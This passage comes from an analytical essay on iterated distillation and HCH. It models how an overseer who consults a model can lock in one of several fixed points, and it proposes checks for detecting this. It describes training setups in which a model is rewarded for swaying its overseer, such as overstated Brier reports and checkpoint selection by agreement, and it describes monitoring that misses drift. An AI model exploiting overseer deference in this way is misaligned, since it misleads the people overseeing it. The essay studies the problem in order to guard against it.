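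The interval theorem reduces the problem because it requires knowing only how people react to single numbers between the baseline and the fixed point. But the developer then has to assume that people don't overshoot when they hear a range. And a system that published only ranges for such questions would collect no new data on reactions to single numbers.

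## Applying the analysis to iterated distillation

Iterated distillation has the same structure as the newspaper's problem, with an overseer in place of the readers. Developers train a model to predict the overseer's answers, and the overseer reads the model's answers before giving their own. Which answers are self-consistent, and which of them training reaches, both depend on how strongly the model influences the overseer.

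### The distillation map

For each question, a model M assigns a probability to every possible answer. Let T(M) be the probabilities of the overseer's answers when the overseer can consult M. If distillation works perfectly, each round replaces M with T(M). So T is the reaction map, and a fixed point is a model that answers every question exactly as the overseer would after consulting it.

HCH is by definition a fixed point of this map. In Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a man called Hugh consults a machine that perfectly imitates how he would answer with the machine's help. Any machine that fits this description satisfies T(M) = M, and several machines might fit it.

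*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2019) instead builds HCH up from an empty policy that never answers. Amplifying this policy once gives a human working alone, and amplifying it again gives a human who can consult humans working alone. Under what Christiano calls simple ergodicity assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point "very similar to HCH". The two definitions agree if T has only one fixed point. If T has several, the sequence can converge to at most one of them, though the others fit Hugh's description equally well.

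T has at least one fixed point if there are finitely many possible answers and the overseer reads a limited number of samples from the model. The chance of each verdict is then a sum of products of the model's probabilities, so T is continuous and Brouwer's theorem applies. If the overseer instead reads a stated probability and changes their mind at a cutoff, T could have no fixed point, as in the school example.

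### Questions that break into smaller ones

In Christiano's example, somebody asks whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and the model doesn't know. The human asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, gets 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and uses these figures to answer the original question. Neither subquestion requires knowing which dissolves better.

In one task from Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the model has to add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where each star can be 0 or 1. The overseer, here a hand-written program, replaces the first star with 0 and then with 1, queries the model for both sums, and adds them. Each subquestion has one fewer star. When no stars remain, the program looks up the function's value.

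If distillation is perfect, the model gets every such question right after as many rounds as the pattern has stars:

1. For a pattern with one star, the overseer needs only two lookups. The model's answers play no part, so the model is right after one round, whatever it said before.
2. For a pattern with two stars, the overseer asks about patterns with one star. The model now answers those correctly, so it is right about two stars after the second round.
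3. The same step works for any number of stars.

The argument also shows that the fixed point is unique. Any two fixed points must agree on patterns with one star, so they agree on patterns with two, and so on. The same argument works for any overseer whose subquestions are smaller than the original question by some measure that can't shrink forever, provided the overseer answers the smallest questions without the model. The model's answer to a question then never influences the training target for that question, so each question's reaction map is constant once the model's answers to smaller questions stop changing.

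Networks imitate imperfectly, and their errors build up with depth. Christiano and colleagues report that the model is always less accurate than the amplified overseer it imitates. The overseer is slightly less accurate on each level of questions than the model is on the level below, because it needs several correct subanswers. If the model copied its target correctly 99 percent of the time, each target needed two correct subanswers, and errors were independent, the model's accuracy would be 99 percent with one star, 97 percent with two and 53 percent with six. The real experiments went much better, probably because the trained model can learn a more direct method instead of following the decomposition.

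A unique fixed point can still be wrong. If the overseer makes mistakes when combining subanswers, the model will learn to make them too. But a different starting model would not have led to a different answer.

### Questions that come back to themselves

Overseers don't always ask smaller questions. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what happens if Hugh passes each question on to the machine. The machine then has to imitate Hugh repeating the machine's answer, so any answer is self-consistent. Another commenter pointed out that the loop can be longer, with A depending on B, B on C, and C on A.

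A third commenter worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined if the chain of questions never ends. He wrote that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

Asking the same question again isn't always harmful, however. Christiano and colleagues did it deliberately in their shortest-path task, where the model has to name the first step on the shortest route from x to y. The program works roughly like this:

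1. It asks the model for the first step and gets a candidate.
2. It flips a coin. On heads it asks the model the same question again, and on tails it picks a random neighbour of x.
3. It checks that both candidates really are neighbours of x.
4. If they are, it asks how far each is from the destination and returns the closer one.

Suppose x has two neighbours, only one of which is on the shortest route. The model names the right one with probability q, and its distances are correct. The program fails only if both candidates are wrong, so it succeeds with probability

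f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)(¾ − q/2)

The only fixed point from 0 to 1 is q = 1. A model that starts out always wrong is right 25 percent of the time after one round, and 53, 77, 92 and 98 percent of the time after the next four.

Without the random neighbour, both candidates come from the model, and the formula becomes f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)², which has another fixed point at q = 0. A model that never names the right neighbour would never learn to, because the program would never receive it as a candidate. The random neighbour removes this bad fixed point by adding candidates that don't depend on the model.

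Some trained networks get stuck in bad fixed points. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) studies HRM, a network that repeatedly refines its own answer to a puzzle. It finds that HRM settles on the first fixed point it reaches, which may be wrong, and stays there for a while or forever. This is an analogy for distillation and not a test of it, because nobody consults HRM between steps, but it shows that a learned process of self-correction can have several fixed points, some of them wrong.

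### An overseer who follows the majority

A constructed example shows how the choice between fixed points works in the loop. An overseer answering a yes-or-no question alone would say yes with probability 0.6. With access to the model, the overseer reads three independent answers from it, follows the majority with probability 0.9, and otherwise relies on their own judgment.

If the model says yes with probability p, at least two of the three answers are yes with probability 3p² − 2p³. The overseer's chance of saying yes is therefore

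g(p) = 0.06 + 0.9(3p² − 2p³)

The 0.06 is the overseer's own 60 percent, which counts one time in ten. The fixed points are about 0.07, 0.47 and 0.95. The slope is 0.37 at the lowest, 1.35 at the middle one and 0.23 at the highest, so retraining moves away from 0.47 and towards one of the others:

| Rounds of retraining | First model at 0.4 | First model at 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
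| 4 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Limit | 0.07 | 0.95 |

The same overseer, with the same opinion and habits, ends up almost always saying yes or almost always saying no, depending on the first model.

The natural starting point is the overseer's unaided answer, since the empty policy in *Capability amplification* leads to it after one round. Here the unaided overseer gives a 0.6 probability of yes, so training ends at 0.95. A majority of three favours the likelier answer more strongly than a single sample does, so training that starts from the unaided overseer exaggerates whichever way the overseer already leans. If yes is correct, training raises the overseer's accuracy from 60 to 95 percent, which is the purpose of amplification, but if no is correct, it raises the error rate by the same amount.

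The number of fixed points depends on the weight w that the overseer puts on the model, which is 0.9 here. The slope is 6wp(1 − p), which is at most 1.5w. So if w is below 2/3, the slope is below 1 everywhere and there is only one fixed point, whatever the overseer's own answer is. If that answer is 60 percent yes, there is only one fixed point for any w below about 0.78.

Consulting more copies makes the problem worse. With a majority of five, the steepest slope is about 1.9w, so the weight w has to stay below 0.53 to guarantee a single fixed point. With eleven, it has to stay below 0.37. Eleven answers from one model contain no more outside information than three, even though they look like separate opinions.

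### Which answer each procedure selects

Christiano distinguishes two versions of HCH that a developer could train. In one, a predictor reports what a human would say after consulting that same predictor. In the other, which he calls max-HCH, a reinforcement learner produces whatever output gets the best evaluation from a human who has consulted it. The two versions again differ in whether training holds the outcome fixed or gives the system credit for changing it.

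**Retraining against a frozen copy.** The developers collect answers while the overseer consults a frozen copy of the current model, then train a new model on those answers. This is repeated retraining, and it ends at a prediction of 0.07 if the first model's prediction is below 0.47 and at 0.95 if it is above.

**Small steps with the live model.** The overseer consults the model as it changes, and each recorded verdict changes the model slightly. If the update treats the verdict as a fixed number, the fixed points and the dividing line are the same as for retraining.

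Christiano and colleagues ran experiments close to this. They trained a second network to imitate the overseer, used it to generate question-answer pairs, and trained the model on those pairs by ordinary supervised learning. A developer could also use such a network to calculate how the model's answers affect the verdict, but using that calculation to improve agreement would train the model towards a different target.

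**Reward for agreement.** Suppose the model states its probability of yes, and the developers reward it for a good Brier score against the verdict of an overseer who has read its answers. A report of about 0.99 scores best. The overseer then says yes with probability 0.96, and the expected penalty is 0.040, compared with 0.043 for the honest report of 0.95. If training tries the whole range of answers, it ends up at about 0.99 wherever it starts.

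If training makes only small changes, the result still depends on where the model starts, but the dividing line moves from 0.47 to about 0.49. A model that starts at 0.4 would end up reporting 0.02 when the truth is 0.06. Reporting 0.02 scores worse than reporting 0.99, but every small change from 0.02 lowers the score.

A simpler reward would give one point whenever the model's answer matches the verdict. A model that always says yes would then match 96 percent of the time, and one that always says no would match 94 percent. Opposite answers get almost the same reward, so a high rate of agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

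**Choosing checkpoints by agreement.** Suppose the developers have three finished models, one at each fixed point, and let the overseer consult each in turn. All three are honest, but their expected Brier penalties are 0.07, 0.25 and 0.04. The developers would therefore pick the last, which is at 0.95. They would prefer, over all three, a model that reports 0.99, because the selection rewards influence, as it did with the fundraising checkpoints.

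Testing all the candidates on one set of verdicts doesn't fully solve this. If the overseer consulted one candidate, that candidate has an advantage. If the overseer consulted none, 60 percent of the verdicts are yes, and the closest candidate is the one at 0.47, which retraining would never have produced. A fair comparison needs questions with known answers.

These results bear on how people would use amplification in practice. The published experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues expect that many important applications would instead learn a reward from the amplified overseer and train the model to maximise it. Christiano's intuition is that max-HCH can probably be as capable as the learning algorithm behind it, while the version based on prediction, which has better incentives, probably can't.

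### A contrarian overseer

Some overseers might distrust the model so much that they always give the opposite answer, so that g(p) = 1 − p. As before, repeated retraining starting from 0.6 alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 forever.

If the model must always give the same answer to the same question, no fixed point exists, because a model that answers yes is retrained to answer no, and vice versa. With a deterministic overseer and answers of limited length, the number of possible models is finite, so exact retraining must eventually return to an earlier model, but it may keep cycling like this instead of settling on one. A model that can answer at random has a fixed point where it answers yes with probability 0.5.

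Letting the overseer consult a random mixture of all earlier models stops the oscillation. If the first model is at 0.6, the next is at 0.4. The mixture of the two outputs yes half the time, so the third model is at 0.5, and so is every later one. Training in small online steps also converges to 0.5. So does training on the Brier score with full credit for influence, because the expected penalty, p³ + (1 − p)³, is lowest at 0.5.

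Christiano and colleagues used a short-range version of this, in which the overseer consulted a running average of the model over about 1,000 training batches. In early experiments, this seemed to make training more stable without slowing it much. An average over all earlier models would probably slow training more, since the overseer would keep getting answers from models that hadn't yet learned the subquestions.

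Averaging can't help a developer choose between fixed points. In the majority example, if every model is above 0.47, their mixture is too, so training still ends at 0.95. Averaging also can't make the contrarian's answer informative, because the model at 0.5 gives the correct probability for a verdict that is the reverse of a coin flip.

### Errors that cross the threshold

So far we have assumed that each new model matches its target exactly, but real models don't. In the majority example, an error matters most when the model is near 0.47.

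Suppose the developers train the first model on verdicts the overseer gave alone, and it learns the observed frequency of yeses. With 100 verdicts, the chance that this frequency is below 0.47 is under 1 percent. With 20, it is about 13 percent, because nine or fewer yeses are enough. If the frequency is below 0.47, later rounds tend to increase the error, and the loop would usually settle at 0.07 even though the overseer leans towards yes.

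Starting from a model that answers yes or no at random is riskier. The overseer follows the majority even when the answers are coin flips, so the first target is 0.51. With 100 verdicts, the next model falls below the threshold about a quarter of the time. An overseer who recognises useless answers and ignores them would avoid this, and Christiano and colleagues rely on the overseer doing so in their description of early training. This is easier when the model produces gibberish than when it produces a confident yes.

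A persistent bias is more dangerous than a single error of the same size. A single error has to reach 13 percentage points to push a model that starts at 0.6 across the threshold. Suppose instead that each new model answers yes five points less often than its target. The first round then moves the model from 0.6 to 0.59 instead of 0.64, the second moves it to 0.58, and it eventually settles near 0.01. In each round the model stays within five points of the verdicts it imitates, so a developer who checked only the imitation error might not notice the problem.

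The threshold also moves closer to the starting point when the overseer is less sure. If the overseer alone would say yes 52 percent of the time, the threshold is at about 49 percent, and a single error of three points is enough to reverse the outcome. Questions that leave the overseer this unsure are often the hard ones for which people most want help.

### What the remedies cost

Several remedies from earlier sections also apply to the distillation loop, and most of them work by making the model less useful to the overseer. Christiano describes the general tension as "the more guarded the human, the less capable the system".

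The most thorough remedy is to record what the overseer says without help and train on that. This corresponds to hiding a counterfactual oracle's answer. The map becomes flat at 0.6, and every training procedure with a proper score has the same honest target. But the model then learns only what the overseer could already do alone, which defeats the purpose of amplification.

A developer can train on a mix of aided and unaided answers. In the majority example, replacing a share u of the training answers with unaided ones has the same effect as cutting the overseer's weight on the model from 0.9 to 0.9(1 − u). With 26 percent unaided answers, the effective weight falls below 2/3, so only one fixed point can remain.

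The price depends on how far the weight falls. For the overseer who leans 60 percent towards yes, the fixed points are:

| Weight on the model | Chance of yes at the fixed points |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 74% |
| 0.75 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 7%, 47% or 95% |

If yes is correct, lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.75 reduces accuracy by nine points compared with the good outcome and rules out the bad one. This trade looks good because the overseer already leans toward one answer. If the overseer is close to undecided, a weight of 0.75 still allows several fixed points, and lowering it further to 0.6 would give up most of the benefit of consulting the model.

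Another option is to hide the model's answer to the question being trained on but let the overseer ask subquestions. This breaks the shortest loops and has little downside when the question divides naturally. However, it also prevents the overseer from usefully revisiting the model's earlier answer. In the shortest-path example, a program that could compare only two random neighbours would find the right one 75 percent of the time, while a program that also uses the model's earlier answer approaches 100 percent. The overseer can also get around the rule accidentally by asking the same question in different words or through a chain of other questions.

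A stricter version gives each question a budget, and every subquestion must have a smaller one. At zero, the overseer has to answer alone. Every chain of subquestions then ends, so the fixed point is unique and doesn't depend on the first model. But the budget doesn't prevent the gradual exaggeration of the overseer's lean. In the majority example, an overseer who keeps asking the same question with one unit less gets 0.6 at budget zero, 0.64 at one, 0.70 at two and about 0.95 at eight.

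Budgets also limit what the system can do. A commenter asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and can ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but added that most people aren't so optimistic. Such a tree contains more than a billion days of work. The task is still hard because nobody in the tree has time to understand the whole theory, so the understanding has to be spread over many people who each know a small piece.

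Conditional questions keep more of the model's ability. The developers could ask what the overseer would say if most of the three answers were yes, and if most were no. The correct replies are 96 and 6 percent, and they don't depend on what the model predicts. From these two replies, the developers can work out the reaction map, including its three fixed points. The replies measure how easily the overseer is swayed but don't establish whether yes is right, and somebody still has to decide how to use that information. Collecting the data also requires deliberately showing overseers answers that the model doesn't believe.

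The decoupled scheme described by Oesterheld and colleagues suits developers who want to use reward instead of imitation. The developers score an answer that the overseer hasn't read, so the model gets no credit for persuading the overseer. With a proper score, the target is then a fixed point again. The developers lose any gains from the model learning to explain itself well, and the choice between 0.07 and 0.95 remains.

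### How steep the loop is likely to be

There is reason for optimism because a real overseer has other sources of information, and can check a calculation, look up a fact or run a test. When the model's answer is one piece of evidence among several, the slope is low. It falls further when the influence passes through other questions, because the slopes around a circle multiply. If A depends on B, B on C and C on A, each with a slope of one half, a change in the answer to A comes back at one eighth of its original size.

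Decomposition helps for the same reason. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes training that starts with tasks small enough for people to do themselves, such as deciding whether one line in a log file is suspicious, and moves on to larger tasks that build on the smaller ones the model has already learned. So training on hard questions starts from a model that has learned easier tasks, rather than from an arbitrary model, and humans have supplied answers at many points that don't depend on the model.

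The experiments give this limited support. Training succeeded even on the shortest-path task, where the model gets the same question again. But in all five tasks the program could query certain basic facts, such as whether two points are connected, and always got the correct answer. It also had a special symbol for subanswers that were inconsistent or inconclusive. These very favourable conditions wouldn't hold for an overseer with a vague question and no way to check the subanswers.

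AlphaGo Zero also converges to a fixed point, where its quick choice of move already matches the result of its search. But the rules of Go provide an independent check. In a comment on his post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), Christiano agreed that this makes AlphaGo Zero better grounded than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

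Pessimists can point out that the slope may rise as the model improves, because an overseer who has found the model right a hundred times has good reason to trust it the next time. The copies also all imitate the same person, so if that person finds a bad argument convincing, every copy is likely to repeat the mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

One reply is that human research has the same weakness, since scientists also build on each other's conclusions and can settle on a shared mistake. That is true, but scientists differ from each other more than copies of one model do, and they keep running into a world that doesn't care what they concluded. How far real judges move towards a model's answer is something developers can measure. (A low slope wouldn't settle two separate worries, that a model might reason with a decision theory that ignores some effects of its choices,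 and that it might simulate hostile agents while making a prediction.)

The model's influence probably differs between parts of the same task. Christiano and colleagues describe an overseer comparing two designs for a transit system. Construction costs can be broken into pieces and compared with similar projects, so the model's influence on those figures should be small. But the overseer also has to decide how to weigh costs today against costs in thirty years, and whose journeys matter most. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn such value judgments along with everything else and eventually help combine the considerations. If the overseer then asks the model how to weigh them, the overseer has no log file or construction bill to check the reply against, and the slope could be close to 1 or above it.

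## Checking a real training run for the effect

Developers can test for these problems with the four checks below. The first can happen before training starts, the second needs several short runs, and the last two happen during the main training run.

### 1. Vary the model's answers at random

This check measures how much overseers' verdicts change when the model's answers change. The developers randomly choose which answers an overseer sees, then record the verdict. If the slope of verdicts against answers is near or above 1, that is worrying because the feedback loop can then have several fixed points.

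Measuring whether a model's answers influence its overseers requires randomisation. Suppose the model is right on 90 percent of questions, overseers who never see its answers are right on 80 percent, and "yes" is correct half the time. These overseers say yes to 74 percent of the questions where the model says yes and to 26 percent of those where it says no. The model had no influence on them, but this 48-point gap could be mistaken for influence. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, avoid this mistake by assigning predictions with a coin flip.

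They also give a formula for the number of cases needed. If the event has probability a after one prediction and b after the other, each group needs about

3.84 · (a + b)(2 − a − b) / (2(a − b)²)

cases. Detecting a difference between 45 and 55 percent takes about 190 cases per group, and detecting one between 49 and 51 percent takes about 4,800. These numbers are minimums. With so few cases, the test would miss a real effect about half the time, and doubling them raises the detection rate to about 80 percent.

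The numbers in this slope estimate are invented. Overseers see three model answers to each yes-or-no question, and the developers randomise how many of the three are yes. Each row covers 200 questions.

| Model answers that say yes | Overseers who then say yes (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 of 3 | 6% |
| 1 of 3 | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 86% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% |

If the model says yes with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance of each row, and averaging the verdicts with those chances gives the reaction map. At p = 0.5, its slope is

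0.75 × (0.86 + 0.96 − 0.06 − 0.14) = 1.215

The standard error is about 0.03, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.15 to 1.28, which is above 1. The estimated map has fixed points at about 10, 49 and 93 percent, and retraining moves away from the middle one.

A shortcut is to average the rows in pairs. On average, overseers say yes 91 percent of the time after a yes majority and 10 percent of the time after a no majority. The difference, 0.81, corresponds to the overseer's weight on the model in the majority example, where several fixed points were possible only when that weight was above 2/3.

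The experiment has to show overseers what they would see in training. If they see only one sampled answer, the reaction map is a straight line whose slope is the difference between the two verdict rates, so it has a single fixed point unless overseers always copy the model. The wrong answers also need credible arguments. Otherwise overseers will reject those answers and the estimated slope will be too low.

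An average can hide a steep slope on some questions. Suppose the difference after yes and no majorities is 0.95 on a quarter of the questions and 0.35 on the rest. The average is 0.5, which looks safe, but on that quarter the slope reaches about 1.4. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge a related limit of their test. Because it compares only overall averages, effects on different cases may cancel, so it can detect an influence but can't rule one out. Developers should therefore estimate the slope separately for each kind of question.

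### 2. Train from different starting answers

The second check tests whether the result depends on the starting model. The developers run the same procedure from several starting models, such as one that leans towards yes and one that leans towards no, and compare the final answers question by question. Differences are worrying if they are larger than those between runs that differ only in their random seeds.

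The most informative starting points are a model that always says no and one that always says yes. If the overseer never becomes less likely to say yes when the model becomes more likely to, accurate training moves the first model up to the lowest fixed point and the second down to the highest. If both reach the same fixed point, it is the only one. This argument covers one question at a time, and it can fail across several questions because a yes to one can be a reason for a no to another.

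Developers may be able to detect the effect before the runs finish. With the invented map above, models that start at 40 and 60 percent are 24 points apart after one round, 29 after two and 47 after five. If the map's slope were below 1 everywhere, the gap would shrink from the start.

Agreement between runs is weak evidence if they all start on the same side of a dividing line. The runs should also use the same method to select checkpoints, since Krueger and colleagues found that selection can change what models learn.

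### 3. Compare calibration with the answer shown and hidden

To check for the effect, the developers hide the model's answer from overseers on a random share of questions, then compare the model's stated probabilities with the verdicts when the answer was hidden and when it was shown. In the majority example, a model that gives yes a probability of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated when overseers have read its answer but 35 points too high when they haven't.

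Amplification is supposed to change what overseers say, so a gap isn't a fault in itself. The gap is worrying if overseers who saw the answer are no more accurate than overseers who didn't. Measuring accuracy requires including some questions with known answers in the sample.

Fybish and Susnjak describe the same idea for deployed models, with a hold-out group receiving standard care whatever the model predicts. This is difficult in a hospital because withholding a useful prediction may harm a patient, whereas hiding an answer from an overseer usually only makes the overseer's verdict less informed.

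*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how large the gap can be in text labelling. The researchers hired 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations, mostly about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by a language model and others saw none.

The group's decision included 40 percent of GPT-4's labels when people worked without its suggestions and 81 to 87 percent when they saw them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels. Its average F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against people who had. The model was the same in both cases, so a developer who graded it only against the second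 set would badly overrate its agreement with independent human judgment.

The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. The label for people who based their vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. The task is subjective, so the experiment can't establish which set of labels was better.

### 4. Track agreement and accuracy together

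The last check tracks, over the rounds of training, how often overseers who work separately give the same verdict and how accurate they are on questions with known answers. If agreement rises while accuracy stays flat, this suggests that the loop is amplifying opinions without adding information.

Suppose overseers pick the right answer 60 percent of the time on half the questions and the wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the other half. Two overseers working independently agree 52 percent of the time, and their accuracy is 50 percent. If they behave as in the majority example, training raises both 60 percent rates to about 95 percent. They then agree 91 percent of the time, but their accuracy is still 50 percent.

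In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, five annotators unanimously chose 8 percent of GPT-4's proposed labels when they worked unaided, and 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. Much of their agreement in the second case came from the shared suggestions, though researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable data.

Questions with known answers are the easiest for overseers to check, so accuracy on them may stay the same while verdicts on harder questions drift. Accuracy may not be defined for value judgments, which leaves the other three checks.

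### How far people move towards a model's answer

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) is the closest published match to the first check. In three preregistered experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, and used hidden instructions to randomise whether the chatbot was right or wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that accuracy was 25 points above the unaided level when the chatbot was right and 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. Switching the chatbot's answer from wrong to right therefore raised accuracy by 40 points, a slope of roughly 0.4.

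The slope appears steeper in other figures from the experiments. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, the 359 participants in one experiment followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. So they were right at least 92.7 percent of the time after correct advice and at most 20.2 percent of the time after wrong advice, a difference of at least 0.72. The two estimates may differ because participants didn't have to use the chatbot, so the figures may not cover the same answers.

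Both slopes are below 1, as expected when people see a single answer. But if overseers followed a majority of three copies as readily as these participants followed one chatbot, the steepest slope would be about 0.6 on the first estimate and 1.1 on the second, so the loop could have one fixed point or several.

The slope also depends on conditions a developer can change. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a third experiment, with 450 people, in which half the participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other participants. If they followed correct advice as often as before, the three-copy slope would fall from 1.1 to about 0.8. However, this remedy requires questions with known answers,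 at least while overseers are learning when to distrust the model.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied the questions on which overseers matter most, choosing ones where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The tasks ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deception, and the researchers showed people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. On 122 test questions, people adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent when it was wrong. Seeing the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5 to 60.9 percent where the model was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy went from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

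The 61 percent isn't a slope, because some people would have made the same mistake without the suggestion. Unaided people got most of these hard questions wrong. To separate the influence of the suggestions from errors people would have made anyway, Xu and colleagues would have had to vary the suggestions at random.

They also tested a form of decomposition in which people answered the subquestions on which the model had low confidence, and the model combined all the sub-answers into a final answer. Accuracy stayed close to the unaided level whether the model had originally been right or wrong. This fits the idea that decomposition reduces the model's influence, but here it also removed the benefit of the model's help. On the deception tasks, the model often wrote subquestions about the topic of a conversation and none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

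What overseers are shown also affects how much they rely on a model. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with help from ten versions of an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, people relied on it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A developer who finds a steep slope could therefore try showing overseers the model's evidence without its conclusion.

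But as the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading versions became harmful. Developers should repeat the first check during training because the overseers change as well as the model.

Reliance may also grow over time. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) divided people's questions to language models about personal matters into requests for a verdict, such as "What should my fitness goals be?", and requests for help in thinking. Among 140,834 messages donated by 52 people, the share of requests for a verdict rose steadily between December 2022 and August 2026. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most common type of request, so asking overseers how much they rely on the model is a poor substitute for measuring it.

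In a preregistered experiment with 520 people, such requests made up 20.0 percent of messages to a partner introduced as an AI and 11.1 percent of messages to one introduced as a human, though both partners were language models. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week study of 1,015 people, in which the share was 5.4 percent with a chatbot that flattered users, 5.5 percent with one that contradicted them and 4.4 percent with a balanced one. This suggests that a model's manner can affect how much people defer to it. Cheng and colleagues measured what people asked for but not how much the answers changed their minds, so their results can't be used to estimate a slope.

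These numbers can't replace a developer's own measurement. A slope of 0.4 on short reasoning puzzles is weak evidence of how far an overseer would follow a model on the value of future transit journeys. Even for one kind of question, people may react differently. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in a sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. A navigation company that tests its forecasts on selected drivers in San Francisco could be misled in this way about the whole Bay Area. Likewise, a slope measured on a few trained overseers may not hold for the hundreds who later supply the training data.

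### Repeated training without an overseer

The human experiments above don't retrain a model on the resulting verdicts. Research on self-distillation, where each new model learns from its predecessor's answers, covers many rounds of training but has no overseer. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, found that repeating the process on the same data cut error by up to 47 percent on standard regression tasks.

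In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) explain why further rounds can undo such gains. They study linear regression with more parameters than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels, and each later model learns from fresh inputs labelled by the previous one. Because the examples can't determine every parameter, each round loses part of what the previous model learned. The early rounds remove mostly noise, but the signal fades too.

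Their formulas show when further rounds start to increase the error. When there are twice as many parameters as examples and the signal lies in one direction of the data that has 25 times the variance of the others, each round roughly halves the inherited noise and shrinks the signal by about 4 percent. If the signal coefficient and noise variance are both 1, the expected squared error is 1.07 for the first model and 0.69, 0.62, 0.71, 0.91 and 1.18 after the next five rounds. The error is lowest after two rounds, and after five it is higher than at the start. The ICML 2026 conference version, *Why Self-Distillation Helps and Hurts*, adds experiments with neural networks that follow the same pattern.

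If the process continues, every starting model ends up predicting zero for everything. The second check would then find perfect agreement between runs that had all lost the signal, so developers also need to track accuracy.

Self-distillation differs from distillation with an overseer because information about the truth enters only through the first labels, while an overseer can add more in every round. The turning point after two rounds is therefore not evidence of how a loop with an overseer would behave. The result does show that improvement in early rounds doesn't guarantee improvement in later ones.

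### Detecting the effect in a stream of data

Monitoring the model's error, an option for developers who can't experiment on overseers, can fail to reveal the effect. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) shows why. The paper studies streams of cases in which predictions change what arrives next. For example, approving one kind of loan application may attract more like it.

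Their method, CheckerBoard, replaces the model's predictions for a while with a fixed pattern:

1. It divides the cases into blocks by one feature, such as income, and predicts 1 in some blocks and 0 in the others.
2. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions.
3. Within each period, it measures whether cases that match the prediction become more or less common.
4. A statistical test compares these changes with the changes among cases that don't match.

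Changes with other causes don't normally coincide with the swaps, so the method can separate them from the effect of the predictions. In simulations, it detected strong effects almost every time, and weaker ones when the periods were longer. It also raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs, although the significance level was 1 percent. It detected no effect in a simulated stream based on credit card data, where only 0.17 percent of cases were fraudulent.

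A standard detector that flags rising error missed the self-fulfilling effects in every simulation, because these effects can make a model look more accurate. CheckerBoard worked less well alongside a model that had already pushed the data stream into a stable state, since little was left to change. These results suggest that developers of a distillation loop should check for the effect early, and that they can't rule it out just because error isn't rising.

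All these tests used simulated effects, because Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset with a confirmed effect. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) describes a later attempt to make a classifier withstand such drift. Gower-Winter and Krempl also later tried their coin-flip test on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The men's effect was so small that the test found it in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000. An item's position is also only a rough substitute for a prediction.

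### The experiment that seems to be missing

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model that imitates an overseer who consults it has several fixed points. Schroeder and colleagues and Xu and colleagues studied people who saw a model's answers, but they didn't train a new model on those people's verdicts and repeat the process. Christiano and colleagues did repeat it, but with a program as the overseer.

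A direct test would combine the first two checks. Researchers would look for a kind of question on which overseers have a slope above 1, then train two models for several rounds, one that starts by always answering "yes" and one that starts by always answering "no". They would use questions with known answers, hidden from the overseers, to check whether either model ended up right. Using a language model as the overseer would be cheaper, but its slope might be very different from a person's.
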